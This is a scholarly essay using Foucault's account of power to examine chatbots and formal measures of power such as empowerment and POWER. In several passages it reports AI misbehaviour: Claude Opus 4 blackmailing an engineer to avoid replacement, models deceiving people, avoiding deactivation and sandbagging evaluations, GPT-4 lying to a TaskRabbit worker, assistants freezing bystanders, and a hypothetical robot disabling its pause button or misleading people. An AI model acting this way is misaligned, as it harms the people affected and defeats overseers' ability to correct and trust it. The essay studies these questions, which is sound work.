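*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, applies the term "power-seeking" to present-day chatbots. Writers on AI risk use the term for future systems that might acquire resources and influence because these would help with almost any goal. The article draws on Bruno Latour, who held that things as well as people can allow, encourage or forbid actions. On this account, a non-human actor seeks power if it tends to extend what it does in ways that would increase its abilities or its control over others.

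Chatbots fit this definition because developers need more data and computing power to improve them. Chatbots keep people talking by flattering them, remembering what they said and imitating human conversation, and these conversations give developers more of that data.

It is worth asking what the growth of chatbots depends on and who benefits from it. But to show that chatbots themselves seek power, the article would have to identify behaviour that the companies' wish for users and data does not explain. Its definition of seeking power is also very wide. The article says that even regulations can seek power as they develop from proposals into laws, and the definition would presumably also cover ivy spreading over a wall. The article calls its account of chatbots preliminary and places chatbots on the same continuum as a hammer.

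### Whether developers have power over a model

Developers train a model, give it instructions and restrict what it may do. In Foucault's sense, they have power over it only if it could behave in several ways and they influence how it behaves. Foucault wrote that "without the possibility of recalcitrance, power would be equivalent to a physical determination". Whether developers have power over a model therefore depends on whether it can resist them.

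Ayala thinks generative AI can resist. He starts from the philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of how tools become unavailable by breaking, going missing or getting in the way. Examples include an overloaded server, a cancelled subscription and a refused request. Ayala adds "oblique generativity", in which a model works properly but produces something relevant to the request that isn't what the user wanted.

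He traces this to the way language models write. For each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, the model calculates a score *z*. It turns the scores into probabilities and then draws a token at random:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T is the temperature setting. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 73 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 per cent at 2.

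Ayala counts an unexpected output as resistance when the user insists on an exact result and has to rewrite the request or change the settings. If the user is experimenting with the model and welcomes whatever it produces, the output is not resistance, because there is nothing to resist.

He argues that companies have already prepared for this sort of use by training models to give the answers customers will want. He calls this form of power "datapolitics" because it treats both people and AI systems as sets of probabilities to predict and adjust. He hopes that humans and machines will resist it together.

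An obvious objection is that Ayala mistakes random variation in a model's output for resistance. He replies that resistance requires neither intention nor consciousness, and that anything that makes the dominant party readjust can count. But by that standard, a knotty plank resists a carpenter who has to change her stroke, and Foucault's distinction between power and capacity disappears for planks as well as chatbots. Ayala could say that a model's deviations, unlike the knots, are relevant to what the user asked, but being relevant to a request doesn't make a deviation a refusal. A developer can also remove nearly all the randomness by lowering the temperature, which looks more like adjusting a machine than governing someone.

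D'Amato, writing about versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accepts that the chatbot speaks and acts but denies that it resists. On this view, even its fluent output stays within the patterns of its training text.

D'Amato compares part of ChatGPT's training to discipline. People write sample conversations for the model to imitate, then rank several of its answers to the same question. A second model learns from these rankings to score other answers, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Discipline in Foucault's work forms subjects, but this training taught ChatGPT to say that it was only a language model without subjective experiences.

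D'Amato thinks these systems also lacked reflexivity, the ability to examine and revise one's own knowledge and attitudes. ChatGPT could state that lying to the TaskRabbit worker was generally unethical, although GPT-4 had told the lie. D'Amato thinks an AI subject would also need a body that feels pain and pleasure, a restless curiosity about the world, and imagination. D'Amato argues that developers should try to build systems with all four features, because only something that can reshape its own conduct can take responsibility for it and negotiate with people about values.

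This standard is much higher than the one in *The Subject and Power*, which the clerk meets even when she does not examine her values. D'Amato also draws on Foucault's late work about how people form themselves as ethical subjects, so the four features may be a test of whether a model could be responsible for its actions. A developer could still have power over a model that lacked them.

Later tests also weaken the claim that models only conform. Ayala cites research in which models deceived people, tried to avoid deactivation, or hid some of their abilities when they detected an evaluation. He is cautious about what these results mean.

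The *Thesis Eleven* article is sceptical about one such test, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The article finds no motive behind the output, because the designers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and the human writing it learned from contains plenty of discussion of blackmail. That writing explains where the model could have found the idea, but not why it chose blackmail over accepting replacement.

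Whether developers have power over a model or only capacity may depend on how they act on it. A developer who changes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, alters the model directly. This is capacity even if the training resembles a school drill, because weights cannot refuse an edit the way a pupil can refuse to practise.

Deliberate underperformance is different because it depends on how the model responds to expected consequences. If a model does badly on a test because a good score would lead to restrictions, the developer's policy on restrictions has changed the model's behaviour. She then has to anticipate how the model will respond, perhaps by disguising the test or changing what follows from a good score, much as the manager has to anticipate what the clerk will do about a deduction. This is government in Foucault's sense, and she can practise it without knowing whether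 the model feels anything.

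## What formal measures of power register

Computer scientists have tried to express power as a number. Some wanted to give a robot something sensible to do when nobody has set it a task, and others wanted to know whether capable artificial agents would tend to take control. Their two best-known measures describe *power to*, since neither formula includes a second party. Both can be applied to one person's decisions, such as when a clerk goes home.

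### Empowerment and POWER

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that designers would not have to rewrite for each new task. They treated an agent's actions as signals that travel through the world and come back to its sensors, and asked how much information could get through:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The agent picks each action with some probability p(a), and the formula uses the probabilities that would maximize I. If each action always leads to its own distinguishable result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results.

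Suppose the clerk can leave at five, six or seven. Her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the manager locks her in until six, she can choose between six and seven, which gives 1 bit. If he holds her until seven, she has only one possible result, which gives 0 bits.

The second measure comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open, which often means not letting anyone switch it off. To state this they needed a definition of power. They treated it as a disposition, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and called their measure POWER:

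POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation. R is a possible goal, written as a reward for every situation, and V\*(s) is the total reward that the best plan for that goal would collect from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards.

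For a clerk who goes home once and stays there, POWER reduces to the average value of her best available option. If each finishing time has a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of *n* options is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Her POWER is therefore 0.75 with three options, 0.67 with two and 0.5 with one.

The 0.5 is odd because a clerk who cannot leave before seven has no control over when she leaves. The number is the average value of whatever she happens to get. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) objects to POWER partly for this reason, and wants a measure of power to track steering and exclude luck.

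### Docking her pay

To see what a deduction does, we need a rule for how the clerk chooses. A common one is the logit rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(option) = exp(value of option) ÷ sum of exp(value) over all options

If she likes the three times equally, she leaves at five on 33 per cent of evenings. If the manager docks her pay for leaving at five, by an amount worth 2 units to her, this falls to about 6 per cent (0.135 ÷ 2.135, where 0.135 is approximately exp(−2)).

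| Situation | Chance of leaving at five | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three times open | 33% | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Locked in until six | 0% | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Held until seven | 0% | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Pay docked for leaving at five | 6% | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |

Empowerment stays at 1.58 bits because she can still leave at five, and leaving at five still has a different result from leaving at six. The calculation doesn't depend on her actual habits because the formula takes the maximum over p(a). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that the probabilities that achieve this maximum are not the ones an empowerment-driven agent acts with.

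POWER stays at 0.75 if "home at five with less pay" is treated as one more result with a randomly drawn value. Subtracting 2 from that value after drawing it would mean that leaving at five is never the clerk's best option, and POWER would fall to 0.67. The score would then reflect the deduction, but it would be the same for a clerk who would lose some money as for a clerk behind a locked door.

These measures could register the effect of the deduction if the calculation covered a longer period. A clerk who loses money every week may be unable to afford a deposit on a flat or an evening course, so she will have fewer options next year. Turner and colleagues themselves use "money is power" as an example. But her having fewer options next year because she is poorer is different from the manager's influence over her evening. A longer calculation also would not register the remark about good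 colleagues, which takes no money from her but may still keep her at work until seven.

Neither measure can fully rank people's positions. A clerk who can leave at five or six and a clerk who can leave at six or seven both have 1 bit, but if each has to collect a child at half past five, only the first has a useful option. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power, which limits how well we can predict what a power-seeking agent would do. Oberman compares a wealthy, housebound person with a poor person who can travel. Each can do things the other cannot, so ranking them with a single number requires a further judgment about which things matter.

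### Changing rewards and evidence

Other formal models do describe how one party shapes another's choices. In 2008 the computer scientists Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes studied a problem they called policy teaching, in which an interested party wants an agent to behave in a certain way. The interested party cannot force the agent, but it can add limited rewards to some situations. It must find rewards that lead the agent, pursuing its own interests, to behave as the interested party wants.

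The manager's version of this problem is easy to solve with the logit rule. If he offers the clerk a bonus worth *b* for staying until seven, she stays with probability exp(*b*) ÷ (exp(*b*) + 2), so he needs a bonus worth about 2.9 units to raise that probability to 90 per cent. If he does not know what she likes, he can offer a small bonus, watch what she does and adjust his estimate. Zhang and Parkes proposed a similar method, which learns an agent's unknown rewards by observing its responses to incentives.

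Somebody can also change a person's choice without changing her rewards, by deciding what she will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order or whom to question, and must report the result honestly.

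A judge faces a hundred defendants, thirty of them guilty. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the thirty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all thirty guilty defendants and for thirty of the seventy innocent ones. The judge knows that each defendant it points to has an even chance of being guilty, which is enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts sixty people, although she knows that only thirty are guilty.

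The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge has reasoned correctly. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had seen no evidence and acquitted everyone. She could always acquit or convict, so her empowerment over the verdict stayed at 1 bit. Dahl's measure of power, M, is 0.6 for the prosecutor's evidence compared with no evidence.

This is close to what Foucault called "modifying the field of information between partners". It also shows that influence through information can work without deception or a weakness in the person influenced. But the model leaves out some ways a judge could respond. She cannot order her own tests or throw the case out because she objects to how the prosecutor runs his office. She can only convict or acquit on what he provides.

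### When people are part of the environment

Turner and colleagues' model contains one agent, and everything else, including any people, is part of the agent's environment. A table describes that environment by giving the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the agent's action.

Suppose a robot manager wants a clerk to be in the office at half past five. If it docks her pay for leaving at five, she is there with probability 0.94. If it carries her back, the probability is the same, because she sometimes gets free. A table that records only where she is has identical entries for the two actions, so any measure of the robot's power that uses only the table must score them alike. The entries could also be the same if the robot were acting on an object, such as a filing cabinet it was trying to keep upright.

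Such a calculation removes the distinction between power and objective capacity. It treats the clerk's decision to stay as a fact about how the world reacts to the robot, like friction. A more detailed table could include her anger, her savings and what she expects the robot to do next, and would probably predict her behaviour better. But the measure would still count only the situations the robot can bring about, whether or not they come about through her choices.

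A second calculation, of the clerk's own empowerment, distinguishes shaping her choice from physically forcing her. She still has 1.58 bits of empowerment over when she leaves if the robot docks her pay, but none if it carries her back without fail and holds her until seven. Foucault's account requires measuring both one party's effect on the result and what remains open to the other.

Turner and colleagues suspect that agents with long-term goals would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not establish this. They say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking would disempower other agents. An agent could gain POWER by learning to read maps, which takes nothing from anyone else, or by locking up everyone who might interfere with it.

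### Measuring what an assistant does to a bystander

One way to study a machine's effects on people is to calculate *their* empowerment with and without its interference. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* for two simulated people sharing a small grid with an AI assistant. The assistant helped one of them, the user, and did not know the goals of the other, a bystander.

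Yang and colleagues used *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's actions and later situations given how she actually acts, rather than the maximum over all the ways she could act. They compared the bystander's score under the trained assistant with her score under an assistant that moved at random, and counted any lower score under the trained assistant as disempowerment.

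This version does register the deduction. The clerk's effective empowerment falls from 1.58 to about 1.28 bits, because she now rarely leaves at five and her choice is easier to predict. But a deduction can also wrongly raise the score. A clerk who prefers leaving at five by 2 units over the other times has only 0.96 bits, since she usually goes at five. If the manager docks her pay by 2 units for leaving at five, she becomes indifferent and her score rises to 1.58. A clerk who always leaves at five because she wants to has 0 bits, the same as one whom the manager always holds until seven.

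This problem does not distort Yang and colleagues' results much, because their simulated people pursue goals in fixed ways and do not respond to incentives. But for the same reason, the experiment covers only interference with what the bystander's actions achieve.

The experiment used 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid, a hundred for each of four kinds of assistant. Each assistant was trained in two ways, either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The assistant disempowered a bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on its kind and training, though it had no instruction to harm her. Sometimes it occupied the square she was trying to reach. In one layout a box trapped her in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing her did nothing for the user.

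The most capable assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three turns. It disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts when it was trying to infer the user's goal, and in 27 per cent when it was maximising the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to get rid of them. The rate may have been lower for the empowerment-maximising assistant because its calculation already allowed for a bystander moving at random.

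Moving a box and freezing the bystander both get her out of the user's way, but Foucault would distinguish between them. Moving the box changes what she can do next, while freezing her leaves her nothing to do for three turns. Yang and colleagues describe freezing as a distinct kind of disempowerment, but both appear in their results as a loss of bits, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which one happened.

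Another assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The formula cannot determine how much each person's empowerment should count, so someone would have to decide that.

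### Counting goals that people can reach

Empowerment counts any distinguishable result, including results nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme example. A person has four possible goals and three turns. A robot can either block all four goals and let her flip seven switches unrelated to them, or freeze the switches and let her reach whichever goal she wants.

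With the switches, she can flip one of seven or do nothing on each of three turns, which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goals, she can produce 13 distinguishable courses of events, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches. A scheduling app that let the clerk change its colours every day but never her finishing time would do much the same.

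Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, therefore measure a person's power by the goals she could reach:

W = log₂ (sum over goals *g* of V(*g*)²)

V(*g*) is the probability that she would achieve goal *g* if she tried. Squaring it gives more weight to reliable success, so a choice between two certain results counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. If she can achieve any of *k* goals for certain, W is log₂ *k*. The robot does not need to know which goal she has.

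Unlike empowerment, this measure includes a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person sometimes follows habit or a social norm, and otherwise chooses by a logit rule that allows for mistakes. A default on the roster can therefore affect the result. Suppose the clerk stays until seven out of habit on half of all evenings and does what she wants on the other half. She would achieve the goal of leaving at five half the time, the goal of leaving at six half the time, and the goal of leaving at seven every time. W is then log₂ (0.25 + 0.25 + 1), or about 0.58 bits, which is one bit less than if she never followed the default, while her empowerment remains 1.58 bits.

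The measure is also lower for long menus. Suppose each option satisfies a different goal, and the clerk picks the right one from the app's *k* options with probability exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + *k* − 1). The measure gives her 1.09 bits with six options and 0.65 with twenty, because she picks the wrong option more often from the longer menu. The original definition of empowerment gives 4.32 bits for twenty options.

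A single deduction is still hard to capture. Heitzig and Potham suggest choosing goals so that every course of events satisfies exactly one of them. The list would then include "home at five on full pay" and "home at five on reduced pay". The deduction makes the first impossible and the second possible, so a clerk who makes no mistakes can still achieve three goals and has 1.58 bits. The measure is designed not to rank goals, so losing money counts as one more thing she might want.

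Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person, and rewarded it only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of her way. When several people are involved, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives most weight to those with the least power. If someone loses her last choice between two things, her power falls from 1 bit to 0, and under the formula no gain to another person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for that loss.

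They acknowledge that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped people reach their goals, and that it might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful to them. A robot that misled people in this way would be exercising power over them, in Foucault's sense, to increase their power to do things. Even when it behaves well, the robot shapes what people can do, as a good teacher does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, later derived a similar measure from explicit axioms, but a robot that maximised it would still govern people in the broad sense of shaping what they can do.

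### An adviser whom people come to rely on

Oberman defines power separately for a person and an AI that can only give her advice. The person's power is the best result she can guarantee whatever the AI tells her. The AI's power is how much it can change what would have happened without it.

In his model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes with use:

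new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly a message encourages it. Suppose the clerk starts with no reliance on a chatbot, each conversation closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full reliance, and none of it fades. After ten conversations her reliance, ε, is about 0.65. If she wants to leave at five and the chatbot always tells her to stay, she can then guarantee leaving at five on only 35 per cent of evenings, even though nobody has removed an option or changed what she wants.

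Oberman considers an AI that earns approval for each answer, and asks when cultivating reliance would earn it more approval overall. In one worked example, the best strategy cultivates reliance in a sixteen-round session but never in a fifteen-round one. Testing the system in short sessions could therefore miss the problem.

The definition of the person's power assumes that the AI sends the worst possible messages, whether or not it ever would. Oberman links this assumption to the republican idea of freedom that Schubert also used. The definition suits the question of domination better than empowerment does.

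Oberman's model of influence suits Foucault less well. On any given round, the clerk either obeys the chatbot or behaves as though it had said nothing. She cannot respond to advice to stay by wondering why and deciding to ask her union about it. Oberman says he leaves out such responses, in which a person uses advice to form a different plan, but Foucault thought they were part of every power relation. At ε = 1, the AI acts through the person as if she were a tool, so by Foucault's definition it would no longer be exercising power over her.

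### Which of Foucault's claims fit a formula

The claim that power acts on actions is the easiest to formalise. We can compare how likely the clerk is to stay past five with and without the deduction. Her chance rises from 67 to 94 per cent with it, so Dahl's M is 0.27. This fits Foucault's remark about arranging probability.

Empowerment is a good measure of Foucault's requirement that people be able to act otherwise, provided we calculate it for one result at a time. A clerk who can leave or stay as she likes has 1 bit of empowerment over where she is at half past six, while a clerk locked in on the tenth floor has none. If she is locked in on the first floor and jumping from the window gets her out half the time, she has about 0.32 bits. This gives us a scale for the cases between power and violence, but still no reason to draw a line anywhere above zero.

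People must also be open to influence, or nobody could govern them. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) treats this openness as a separate capacity, plasticity, defined as how much an agent can be influenced by what it observes. A clerk who leaves at five no matter what the manager says or deducts from their pay has plenty of empowerment but, in this matter, no plasticity.

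Freyenhagen's reading of "effects of domination" can also be quantified. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the clerk could get any of the three finishing times by asking but believes that nobody ever gets the roster changed, her objective empowerment is 1.58 bits and her subjective empowerment is 0.

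Foucault's claim that power exists only in action does not fit these measures well. Empowerment, POWER and Oberman's guarantee all give a person a score before she has done anything, as Morriss would expect. However, the formulas are consistent with Foucault's claim that power depends on relations, since the manager's score falls if the payroll office stops carrying out his orders.

Foucault's account of how power forms people is much harder to formalise. Suppose the manager's remark raises the value the clerk places on staying until seven by 2 units, so that she now stays with probability 0.79. A bonus worth 2 units would have the same effect, so the logit rule gives the same result whether her values have changed or she is paid more. A modeller could let her values change over time, which Oberman leaves to future work. But the modeller would then have to choose, with no calculation to settle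 it, whether to judge the result by the values she had before the remark or the ones she has now.

Foucault also said that a power relation leaves room for responses that nobody expected. Each of these models starts with a list of what people can do, and someone has to think of a response before adding it to the list. The clerk's list has three entries, which don't include persuading the rest of the accounts department to walk out with her at five.
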